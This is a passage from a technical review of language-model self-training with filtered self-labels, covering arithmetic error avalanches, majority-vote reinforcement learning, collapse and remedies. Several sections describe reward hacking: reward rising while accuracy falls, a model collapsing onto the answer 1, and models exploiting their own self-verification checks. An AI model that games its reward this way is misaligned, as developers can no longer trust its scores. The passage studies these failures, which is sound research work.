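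Checking only the moves worked much better than checking only the finish. The problem states the finish, so a model can copy it to the end of any path, even one with an impossible jump. Checking only the finish would then accept nearly every wrong answer. Checking the moves covers the whole path, and if the model has learned to end at the stated finish, a wrong turn will usually force it to make an invalid move later, which the checker catches.

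Voting used three models and kept only paths on which all three agreed. It performed about as well as the full checker without checking whether moves were valid. A long path can go wrong in many ways, so three separately trained models are unlikely to write the same wrong sequence. In the experiment with more locations, the labels that passed the vote were more than 99.7% accurate, so a checker had almost no errors left to remove.

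We can infer little from this result about votes on multiple-choice questions, such as the science questions that Bahuguna used, because wrong answers match much more easily there. Models agree on a wrong maze path only if they match at every move.

In the longer-path experiment, the mazes also get easier in one respect as the paths grow. Every maze has 30 locations, so a path with nine moves leaves 20 locations for dead ends, while a path with 25 moves leaves four. The model has to write a longer answer but has fewer chances to take a wrong turn. The experiment with more locations instead keeps the path at nine moves and increases the number of possible wrong turns.

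### The error avalanche

Wrong labels that pass the filter can make the next model worse at labelling the next level. That model's labels then contain more errors, which make the following model worse again. Lee and colleagues call this an *error avalanche*. In reverse addition, a model trained on self-generated labels for n-digit sums was usually less accurate on (n+1)-digit sums than those labels were.

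Small losses in label accuracy build up over repeated rounds. Suppose new labels are always 95% as accurate as the last set the model trained on. Without a filter, label accuracy falls from 100% to 60% after ten rounds and 36% after 20. With a filter that accepts 90% of correct labels and 5% of wrong ones, new labels stay about 95% accurate before filtering and 99.7% accurate afterwards.

The filter keeps errors from compounding because it removes most of the new ones before the next model can learn from them. But the calculation assumes that the filter works equally well in every round, which won't hold if the model learns the errors that pass.

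Adding more self-labels can make results worse. Lee and colleagues trained ten models on reverse addition of up to 10 digits, then had each model label between 10,000 and 1 million 11-digit sums. They kept the total number of 11-digit examples seen in training the same, so examples from smaller sets were repeated more often. Larger sets gave worse results for models that started below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, but set size had no clear effect for more accurate models.

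A model that is 97% accurate would produce about 300 wrong labels in the smallest set and 30,000 in the largest. It may be able to memorize 300 exceptions, but 30,000 different examples of the same kind of mistake are more likely to teach it a wrong rule.

Accuracy can also decline over several rounds for other reasons. *Better, Faster* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for five rounds with STaR or ReST-EM and tested it on medical questions. With both methods, accuracy rose and then fell. The paper suggests that the model overfitted on easy samples. Wrong final answers are an unlikely cause because both methods use an answer key.

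### Which errors do the most damage

To find out how many errors start an avalanche, Lee and colleagues added wrong labels to reverse addition after round 5 or round 20 and continued for five more rounds. They tested four kinds of error:

- replacing the answer with a random number of the same length;
- changing the last three digits at random by one up or down;
- removing one to three of the last digits;
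- changing digits and then removing some.

The last three kinds imitate the model's own mistakes, which were mostly missing digits near the end or digits off by one. In every case, the model tolerated errors up to a certain level, beyond which accuracy on the next difficulty crashed. The imitated mistakes did more harm than the random numbers.

Random answers have no pattern that the model could apply to new problems, so correct addition remains the best rule for predicting the labels. But when answers are missing digits, a model can learn to stop early, and it will then do so on new problems too. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar difference in reinforcement learning, where random checker errors mostly slowed training but some systematic ones ruined it.

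*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) proves that, in linear regression, repeated self-training reduces random error but increases systematic error, so total error first falls and then rises.

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the 19-digit labels with random numbers of the same length, and the model still performed well. They left the gold data and the earlier self-labels unchanged, so the share of wrong labels in the full training data was below 80%. If half of the training examples came from the newest set, as in the usual procedure, about 40% would have been wrong.

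In a comparison at similar label accuracy, the model's own errors did more damage than random errors. A test that adds random noise therefore probably overestimates how many real self-labelling errors a model can tolerate.

The model tolerated more errors after round 20 than after round 5. By then it had trained on many more lengths and could solve sums further beyond its training range. One bad set of labels may have less influence when the model has already trained on correct examples of many lengths. Filtering may therefore matter most in the early rounds, but the experiments tested only two starting points.

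Later training did not correct the old mistakes. After further rounds, Lee and colleagues retested the model on the 19-digit problems it had labelled wrongly. Its accuracy on them fell because it had memorized the wrong answers. It could still do well on longer sums, apparently treating the wrong labels as exceptions. Developers therefore can't find old errors by asking the model the same questions again, since it will tend to repeat what it memorized.

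### What may not carry over

The filtered runs all used 14-million-parameter models that had trained on millions of correctly labeled examples of a single task. Lee and colleagues also tested pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on reverse addition. The 3-billion-parameter model generalized further than the 1-billion one, and both improved faster than the 14-million-parameter model. But self-training on reverse addition worked without a filter even for the smallest model, so these results don't show how well the filters would work on larger models.

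A larger model can also be too weak at a task initially for self-labels to help. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* suggests, from its logic-puzzle experiments, that a model needs about 30% initial accuracy before the useful part of its self-judgements outweighs the noise. That threshold is a rough estimate, because the smallest model started far below it and the next one just above it.

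Self-training also fails on some tasks because models generalize too poorly to harder problems. Lee and colleagues give multiplication without intermediate steps as an example. In *Transformers Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that repeated self-training can extend the length of reasoning a transformer can handle, but their proof covers only particular kinds of task.

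Arithmetic also makes it easy to control difficulty, because a program can generate any number of sums with a chosen number of digits. Competition problems and questions in ordinary language have no such clear scale of difficulty. If a batch mixes problems of different difficulty, the length filter may discard correct short answers, and some problems may be too hard for the model to label reliably.

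As training continued, the models could handle larger jumps in difficulty, and an accelerated schedule reached perfect accuracy on 10-by-10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But in this proof of concept, Lee and colleagues chose the new problems by measuring accuracy on harder test problems, which requires the gold labels that self-training is meant to avoid. A practical version would need another way to estimate which problems the model can already solve.

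Finally, every problem had exactly one right answer. A maze with loops could have several correct paths and split the vote, as a Sudoku with several solutions could. The relative length filter would be of little use for essays, which have no known length.

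## What happens when a model keeps training on its own votes

Lee and colleagues took votes among three or five separately trained models. Training a single model on votes among its own samples, with an update after every batch of problems, takes less compute. But each update makes the winning answer more common, so it is more likely to win the next vote, whether or not it is right.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

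Zuo and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2025 as *test-time reinforcement learning*. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority answer and 0 if it does not. Liao and colleagues later combined this method with checking programs.

The table gives scores that *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The last column gives the scores of a model trained on the gold labels of the same test problems.

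| Test | Before training | Trained on votes | Trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The last column is an upper bound, since that model trained on the correct test answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the model could have memorized many of the answers.

Test-time reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate than its first vote, unlike a single round of training on fixed votes, because the vote itself may improve. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites Zuo and colleagues' result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where a vote of 64 samples was right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% afterwards. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate than the original vote.

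Shafayat and colleagues studied the same reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Wilson and colleagues cite the paper both for early gains close to those from gold labels and for the collapse that can follow. The collapse is a case of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at the task.

*R-Zero* (He et al., 2025) adds a second model that writes the problems. This model gets the highest reward for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident, which supplies problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless. The solver then trains on its own majority votes. But a vote with 50% agreement is weak evidence, and as the solver improves, problems must get harder to keep its agreement near 50%. The labels are therefore likely to become less accurate over the rounds, even as the solver gets better.

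### How votes sharpen a model

He and colleagues work out what a fixed vote does to a model. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which keeps the trained model from changing too much. The penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. If p is the probability that the model gives the majority answer, the best trade-off between reward and penalty changes it to

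p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In other words, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β).

With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. A majority answer with a probability of 40% has odds of 0.67. One full update raises the odds to 1.81, or 64%, a second raises them to 4.93, or 83%, and a third brings the probability to 93%. The calculation is the same whether or not the majority answer is correct. If the 40% answer is wrong and the right answer starts at 35%, the right answer falls to 21% after one update and 10% after two.

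In practice, β is often much smaller. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 0.005, which makes the factor e^200. The best trade-off after a single vote is then almost complete agreement. Training takes many steps to reach it only because each update moves the model a small part of the way.

A theorem by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer to a problem never changes and that its share keeps rising. Under these assumptions, they prove that the share approaches 100%. The model keeps its original mix of rationales for the majority answer and loses the rationales for other answers. Rejection sampling with an answer key is meant to produce the same kind of distribution, with the gold label in place of the majority answer.

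He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward based on confidence instead of votes. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

One of Ye and colleagues' test-time experiments shows sharpening clearly. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved seven of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, and 6.9% of all its attempts were right. After training on votes, it solved two of the problems on every attempt and never solved the other 28. Its average accuracy hardly changed, but it no longer solved five problems that it had occasionally solved before.

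The theorem explains why accuracy rises and why it stops rising, but it doesn't explain a collapse. It assumes that the majority answer to each training problem never changes, so the model ends up giving the answer that won the first vote. Its accuracy on those problems then equals that of the first vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single sample. Accuracy can fall below that level only if some majority answers that were correct at first change, which the assumption rules out.

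### How long the gains last

He and colleagues did observe collapses when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on gold labels. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

They varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples per problem, the batch size for updates and the strength of the KL penalty. Some settings delayed the decline a lot, but it eventually occurred with nearly all of them. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

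Rewards based on confidence failed in other ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole solution, the solutions became too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. When the reward favored low average entropy, the model repeated itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest methods to decline.

The size of the training set affected whether training collapsed. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each and with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and led to reward hacking with 512 or more. In three repetitions with different random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. Training went through the smallest set 600 times and the largest only about once, so frequent repetition of the same problems can't explain the collapse.

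He and colleagues suggest that a model can fit a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set changes its behaviour more widely. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice as high with 512. Another likely reason is that the model soon gave the same answer every time to nearly all of the 32 problems, so the updates largely stopped.

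Training on small sets stayed stable even when the votes were wrong. He et al. selected 32 problems for which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong but appeared in more than 40% of them. After the first 100 steps, none of the labels used in training was right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

That gain can't have come from learning correct answers to the training problems. Part of it may have come from learning to put answers in the required form. A base model, which has had no training in following instructions, often fails to do this, and rewarding any answer that the checker can read would help. Another group has explained early gains from confidence rewards in the same way, as He and colleagues mention.

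The outcome also depends heavily on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on their own votes for 1,024 problems. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, improved reliably in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as its answers converged on a single output.

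A different source of reward may avoid the decline. He and colleagues tested *self-verification* on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it equalled the target. Around step 200, the model's verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own checks. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct expressions kept rising.

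Countdown suits self-verification because checking a sum is much easier than finding the right expression. The comparison run used an entropy reward, so the experiment doesn't show directly that self-verification outlasts voting. The results also depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-trained version learned with both and rose from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

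### A collapse onto the answer 1

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems with majority voting and recorded which answers it gave as it collapsed. Each answer could apparently earn up to 2 points, one for agreeing with the majority and one for being readable. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

By the end, the model answered 1 to almost every problem. The correct answer was 1 for about 2.4% of the problems, so those were the only ones it still got right.

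The written reasoning could remain sound even when the final answer was wrong. In one example, the task is to add the two values of x at which a curve has vertical asymptotes. A model trained on votes finds −2/3 and −1 and correctly adds them to get −5/3, but then gives 1 as its final answer.

A mistake on one problem can spread to others because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. In Ye and colleagues' simplified model, each possible answer has a score that depends partly on the problem and partly on a constant that is the same for all problems. Rewarding the answer "1" on one problem raises that answer's constant, which makes "1" more probable on every problem.

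Suppose training adds 2 to this constant. If the answer 1 had a probability of 10% on some problem, its odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 45%. The answer 1 can then win majority votes on problems where it used to be rare, and each win raises the constant again.

The model can't leave this state through further training on votes. If every sample gives the answer 1, they all get the same reward and the updates stop. If one sample gives a different answer, even the correct one, training makes that answer less likely.

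The KL penalty gives little protection because it adds up over all the words in a solution, so changing a one-word answer adds much less to it than changing a long rationale. Ye and colleagues found that the answer moved away from the reference model much faster than the reasoning did.

A stronger model delays the problem. Qwen3-14B-Base started at 76.3% on the validation problems, peaked at 79.8% and finished at 75.1% after ten passes over the data. It lost all its gains, though it came nowhere near a complete collapse.

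### When wrong votes cancel

Training on votes can still work even though wrong votes can do this much damage. Wilson and colleagues argue that a wrong vote on one problem has little effect by itself, because each update combines the contributions of many problems. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

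Training on each problem moves the parameters in some direction. The majority answer moves them in the same direction as the gold label unless the majority is wrong. In that case, the difference between the two updates is an error, and the overall effect of these errors depends on whether they point the same way across problems.

Suppose B contributions all have length s, and their average alignment is ρ. An alignment of 0 means that the directions are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The length of their sum is

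s √(B (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

Unrelated errors mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of B. When errors share a direction, their sum eventually grows in proportion to B, as fast as the useful part of the update.

Suppose 30% of the votes in a batch are wrong, each error is as long as a normal contribution, and the gold contributions have an alignment of 0.02, close to the 0.022 that Wilson and colleagues measured on problems where the majority was right. The table gives the length of the summed errors as a share of the gold update's length.

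| Problems in the batch | Errors have no shared direction | Errors have an alignment of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22% | 45% |
| 2,560 | 8% | 43% |

A larger batch removes most of the unrelated errors but hardly reduces the others.

Before training, the errors from wrong votes in Qwen3-4B-Base had an alignment of only 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. The first training batch contained 76 usable problems where the majority answer was wrong. The vote-based update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong labels.

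Wilson and colleagues then compared different kinds of error on the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They started with gold rewards and reversed some of them, either at random or by length, taking the reward away from the longest correct solutions and giving it to the shortest wrong ones. The last column gives the cosine between the resulting update and the gold update, where 1 means the same direction and a negative value means a partly opposite one. These are estimates for very large batches, and sampling error can push them slightly above 1.

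| Reward | Solutions with the wrong reward | Cosine with the gold update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Gold, reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold, reversed at random | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Gold, reversed by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Gold, reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold, reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The results for random errors agree with the earlier calculation that a checker's errors multiply the average update by T − F. If 30% of rewards are reversed at random, T is 0.7 and F is 0.3, so the update is 40% as long but has the same direction. By contrast, the length rule introduces the same bias on every problem, so even a 10% error rate changes the direction noticeably.

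The table also shows that majority voting gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of solutions. When the majority answer is wrong, some solutions can still get the right reward. Suppose four of 16 samples share a wrong answer, two are right and the other ten give different wrong answers. Majority voting wrongly rewards four solutions and wrongly rejects two, but it correctly rejects the other ten. Fewer rewards are correct in this way as the model sharpens and more of its samples agree. If 14 samples share the wrong answer and two are right, all 16 rewards are wrong.

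Rahman and colleagues tested a harsher kind of error by replacing gold labels with each model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% replaced, but Llama models got worse once 50% were replaced. This fits the idea that errors specific to each problem do limited harm, although the share of wrong labels that training can tolerate depends on the model.

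### What happens after 20 steps

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with votes and once with gold labels. After 20 steps, they drew 64 samples for each MATH-500 problem:

| Measure | Before training | Gain with votes | Gain with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single sample | – | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of a vote of 64 | 74.7% | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

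Training on votes gave about 90% of the gold-label run's gain in single-answer accuracy, but only a quarter of its gain in majority-vote accuracy, which ended at 77.2% compared with 84.5% for the gold-label run. This is close to what the sharpening argument predicts, because the model mostly learned to give its own majority answer on the first attempt.

Sharpening can't explain all of it, though. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After the model trained on votes for other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new samples without training would have corrected. About 4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong.

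There were already signs of trouble in this short run of 20 steps. The share of solutions with a readable answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20, and the model's entropy rose sharply after step 15. Wilson and colleagues did not study what happened after step 20.

The errors from different steps were also slightly related. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors of two steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold updates. Their sum therefore grew a little faster than it would have with independent errors. The difference is negligible over nine steps but could matter over a thousand.

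### How far the two accounts conflict

Wilson and colleagues stopped their runs at 20 steps, while He and colleagues followed some for about 1,000. Training can succeed early and collapse later, so most of the results are compatible.

The explanations differ more. The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so under it, training on other problems can't correct a wrong majority or spoil a right one. Wilson and colleagues say that problems affect one another through the model's shared parameters, and that training fails when errors on different problems push those parameters in the same direction. The collapse onto the answer 1 supports this view, because the model learned the same mistake on every problem. The collapse resembles the error avalanche in arithmetic, where answers with missing digits did more damage than random ones.

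He and colleagues also found that training on some problems can affect a model's answers to others. They trained a model separately on six problems where its most confident answer was mostly wrong, and it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. This is weak evidence of general improvement because they tested only two problems, and the model's most confident answer to each had usually been right in the earlier experiment.

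The accounts disagree more directly about repeated problems. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when a model sees the same problems repeatedly, and recommend fresh, varied ones. In He and colleagues' runs, 600 passes over 32 problems were safe, but a single pass over 16,384 was not. The small set may have been safe because training on it largely stopped once the model's sampled answers agreed.

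A close match between the vote and gold updates at the start also doesn't guarantee that training on votes will help. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an estimated cosine of 0.997 between the two updates before training, but Rahman and colleagues found that it did not benefit from training on votes.

A longer experiment could test the two explanations by training a model on its own votes until it collapses and measuring how closely its errors align at regular intervals. If the errors begin to align before accuracy falls, Wilson and colleagues' explanation is probably right. If accuracy falls while the errors remain unrelated, something else must cause the collapse.

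Researchers could also change the errors directly. One training run would leave out problems whose majority answer is also the majority answer for many other problems in the batch. A second run would leave out the same number of problems with equally inaccurate labels, chosen without regard to whether their answers repeat. If only the first run avoided collapse, repeated answers would be the likely cause of the collapse.

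### What keeps repeated voting stable

The labels should come from the current model's votes. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate, but training on them reproduced much less of the update that gold labels would produce. Reinforcement learning already draws new samples during training, so voting with the current model requires no extra sampling.

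Another option is to train on few problems, which suits test-time training. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then levelled off without collapsing. But training can stay stable and still remove useful alternatives, as it did with the Llama model that lost its occasional right answers on AIME.

Choosing problems of suitable difficulty doesn't seem to be enough to make training on votes work. Rahman and colleagues used only problems that the model solved between one and 15 times in 16 attempts, but most of their models still failed when trained on their own votes. They also needed gold labels to choose these problems, so the same selection couldn't be done on unlabelled data.

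Ye and colleagues tried to block the shortcut through the final answer. Their method, OM-GRPO, still computes the reward from the answer, but the update doesn't change the probabilities of the words in the answer itself. To earn more reward, the model has to change its reasoning. The method also makes two changes to the reward:

- A solution's reward is the share of votes for its answer, so minority answers get some credit.
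- The model reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short final answer after each pair. With eight solutions, this adds 56 votes without writing any new rationales.

The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming and other skills.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Majority vote, best checkpoint | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
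| OM-GRPO | 35.2% | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Gold labels | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

OM-GRPO came within 0.7 points of training on gold labels for all three models. Restoring updates to the answer words lowered the averages by 0.5 to 1.1 points and brought back the collapse. Training remained stable when the answer words received a quarter of the normal update, but performance declined slowly with half and collapsed quickly with three quarters.

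On Qwen3-14B-Base, OM-GRPO peaked at 80.6% and finished at 80.3%, keeping nearly all of its gain. On the smallest model, it took 59 seconds per step, compared with 38 for ordinary voting. The paired comparisons accounted for most of the difference. Drawing 64 full solutions per problem instead of eight took much longer still and did not noticeably raise the average score.

A weak verifier is no safer than a vote when the model trains against it repeatedly. Ye and colleagues replaced the vote with rewards from a model that scores reasoning steps. They tried three such models, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 2.2% within about 40 training steps.

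Yang and colleagues instead give less weight to problems on which the model already agrees with itself. In a run on AIME 2024, the share of answers that agreed rose much faster when the model trained on votes than when it trained on gold labels, and accuracy levelled off at about step 125, after agreement had reached its limit. Their method counts the different answers to each problem and reduces the problem's weight if there are very few. It also uses the model's confidence to choose among the answers.

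For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the version that did best on AIME raised the score on that test from 22.1% to 23.5%, on AMC from 52.3% to 56.5% and on MATH-500 from 80.4% to 81.5%. The penalty can practically remove a problem from training. If three problems in a batch have one, two and ten distinct answers, the formula reduces the weight of the first to about 0.0001. The penalty also removes problems on which the model's answers agree because they are right.

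Preparation before reinforcement learning can matter more than the choice of reward. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on about 43,500 problems with full, verified rationales. The model then improved when it trained on votes, and it improved more if it had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not work. This method needs many verified rationales, but developers can use them once and then train on unlabelled problems.

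Stopping early is the simplest safeguard. The majority-vote scores in the OM-GRPO comparison come from the checkpoint that scored best on a labelled validation set, and they are well above the untrained models' scores. A few hundred problems with gold labels, held out from training, may therefore be enough to keep most of the benefit, although they have to resemble the unlabelled problems.

He et al. compare models before a longer run by how many training steps each takes to collapse. They define collapse as the step at which less than 1% of the vote-based rewards match the gold rewards. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from later training with gold labels. Testing seven models this way took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs. The test needs gold labels to detect collapse under this definition, although He et al. say it needs none.

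Even without gold labels, developers can track how often the same answer wins the vote on different problems. A varied set of mathematics problems should not have the answer 1 almost every time, so a rapid rise in one answer's share is a reason to stop training. This check would have caught the collapse that Ye and colleagues recorded, but it would miss a model that settles on a different wrong answer for each problem.

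## How much data each filter discards, and what can be done with it

Discarding a sample can cost developers in three ways:

- *Wasted computation.* The model has to write 1/yield samples, on average, for each one that passes.
- *Rejected correct samples.* The filter throws away a share 1 − T of the correct samples, which could have gone into training.
- *Lost problems.* If the filter rejects every sample for a problem, the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

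Yield, the share of generated solutions that the filter keeps, can be low because the model is rarely right or because the filter rejects correct solutions. A model that is right 10% of the time has a yield of 10% with a perfect checker, and the only waste is the computation spent on wrong solutions. A model that is right 80% of the time also has a yield of 10% if its filter accepts one in eight correct solutions and no wrong ones. Improving the filter would help only in the second case.

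Losing every correct solution to a problem usually does more harm than losing one of several. In the Godot study's programming experiment, discarding three quarters of the correct candidates hardly changed accuracy, as long as enough remained. But the problems that drop out are mostly hard ones, which are the most useful for the next round of training.

### Thirty-two attempts and a perfect checker

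Suppose a model writes 32 solutions to each problem and a perfect checker filters them. On a problem the model solves half the time, 16 solutions pass on average. On a problem it solves 2% of the time, the average is 0.64, and the chance that nothing passes is 0.98³², or 52%. Even with a perfect checker, the easier problem supplies 25 times as many training examples on average.

A checker that rejects half of the correct solutions hurts the harder problem most. The easier problem still has eight solutions on average and almost never drops out. For the harder one, the chance of keeping no solutions rises from 52% to 72%.

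In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B try 100,000 mathematics problems eight times each. It solved about 34,000 at least once, so two thirds of the problems dropped out. It could have solved some of these with more attempts, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time still fails all eight attempts 43% of the time.

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used training set with solutions written by GPT-3.5. They looked at the part that adds new solutions to the MATH competition problems, which have five difficulty levels. The hardest level has the most problems, but 51.1% of them had no new solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of all the solutions.

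Majority voting favours easy problems for a different reason, which is the agreement threshold that developers set. Without a threshold, no problem is discarded, because every problem has a most frequent answer. Suppose at least half of 32 samples must agree, and the model's wrong answers are all different. A problem that the model solves 80% of the time almost always passes, with about 26 agreeing solutions. A problem that it solves 30% of the time passes only 1.4% of the time, although its most frequent answer would nearly always be right.

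Lowering the threshold would recover those labels, but it would also let in problems where the most common answer is wrong and has the same share of the votes. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, an answer checker usually rejects every sample, while a majority vote with no threshold usually accepts a wrong answer as the label.

### More attempts at hard problems

A cap on the number of solutions per problem, such as ReST-EM's limit of ten, would reduce the imbalance in the example from 25 to 1 to about 16 to 1. It can't supply more solutions to the harder problem. Tong and colleagues instead varied the number of attempts, using one of two rules:

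- *Uniform.* The model keeps trying each problem until it has 40 correct solutions.
- *Prop2Diff.* The target is proportional to the share of attempts that fail, with 192 solutions for the hardest problems and at least one for every problem.

Under both rules, the model gives up on a problem after a maximum number of attempts. Collecting k correct solutions takes k/p attempts on average, so for the two problems in the example the rules work out as follows:

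| Rule | Right 50% of the time | Right 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts | 16 solutions | 0.64 solutions |
| 32 attempts, keep at most ten | 10 solutions | 0.64 solutions |
| Uniform | 40 solutions from 80 attempts | 40 solutions from 2,000 attempts |
| Prop2Diff | 96 solutions from 192 attempts | 188 solutions from about 9,400 attempts |

The last few problems require a very large number of attempts. With a limit of 2,048 attempts, more than 90% of the problems reached the Uniform target, and the model generated about 5 million solutions to produce a training set of roughly 590,000. Reaching 90% under Prop2Diff required a limit of at least 8,000 attempts and more than 15 million solutions. Tong and colleagues aimed for over 95% and generated about 150 million solutions, which took about 160 days of computation on one A100 graphics processor. They suspect that 85% or 90% would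 have worked nearly as well but did not test this.

They then trained four models on sets of about 590,000 solutions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Equal attempts per problem | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

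Prop2Diff raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on MATH by almost seven points, but it lowered all four models' accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The two stronger models gained only about a point on average. Tong and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned most of what they could from the training problems, in which case new problems would help more than new solutions.

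A single solution did little for hard problems. Giving every problem at least one solution, while otherwise keeping the number of attempts equal, barely improved accuracy on MATH. Easy problems needed far fewer solutions, and guaranteeing one per problem in small Prop2Diff training sets raised accuracy on GSM8K by about eight points.

The comparison keeps the training set the same size, but the difficulty-based rules used far more computation. Tong and colleagues reply that developers do this computation only once and can reuse the data for many models. That works here because one model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, generated all the solutions. In self-training, the latest model generates new solutions every round, so the computation has to be repeated each time.

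Extra attempts at hard problems also require a very accurate checker. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, only 27% of the solutions accepted by the filter from the earlier examples (T = 0.9, F = 0.05) are right. Thirty-two attempts would add about 1.6 wrong solutions to the training set, while sampling until 40 solutions pass would add 29. With a majority vote, extra samples mostly confirm the answer the model already gives most often.

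### Training on the rejected samples

The developers have already paid for the rejected samples, so they may as well look for a use for them. V-STaR, for instance, trains a verifier on them. DPO can train the model itself on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. If k of n solutions are correct, there are k(n − k) possible pairs, and the average number is

n(n − 1)p(1 − p)

With 32 attempts, this gives 248 pairs for the problem the model solves half the time and 19 for the one it solves 2% of the time. The imbalance falls from 25:1 to about 13:1. A problem the model solves 98% of the time also has 19 pairs, so very easy problems no longer dominate.

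Pairing correct solutions with wrong ones doesn't help when all 32 solutions are wrong, which happens in 52% of cases for the harder problem. Reinforcement learning that compares each reward with the group's average has the same limitation, because 32 failures all get the same reward. Penalizing every failure would make those solutions less likely without showing the model a correct one.

Treating rejected samples as wrong can also do harm, because a filter may have rejected many correct ones. The share of rejected samples that really are wrong is

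(1 − p)(1 − F) / (1 − yield)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its filter rejects half of the correct solutions and all of the wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the filter rejects 45 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, so 82% of the rejected solutions are correct. Du and colleagues' length-based consistency filter kept only 7.6% of Llama's solutions. If Llama was as accurate on those problems as on the test, about 77% of the rejected solutions were correct.

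Such a filter can still be good enough for fine-tuning on accepted samples, where precision matters more than yield. Training against rejected samples requires evidence that they are wrong, so the logic-puzzle study left out solutions on which the model's verdicts were split.

### How strict a filter should be

In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) varied the strictness of a filter. They trained a reward model that reads two responses to a request, writes a rationale and chooses the better response. Each of three self-training rounds began with 750,000 unlabelled pairs. The filter removed malformed and very long outputs, then kept the labels the model was most confident in. Keeping 500,000 labels per round gave the best results on two tests of judging ability, ahead of both 300,000 and 700,000.

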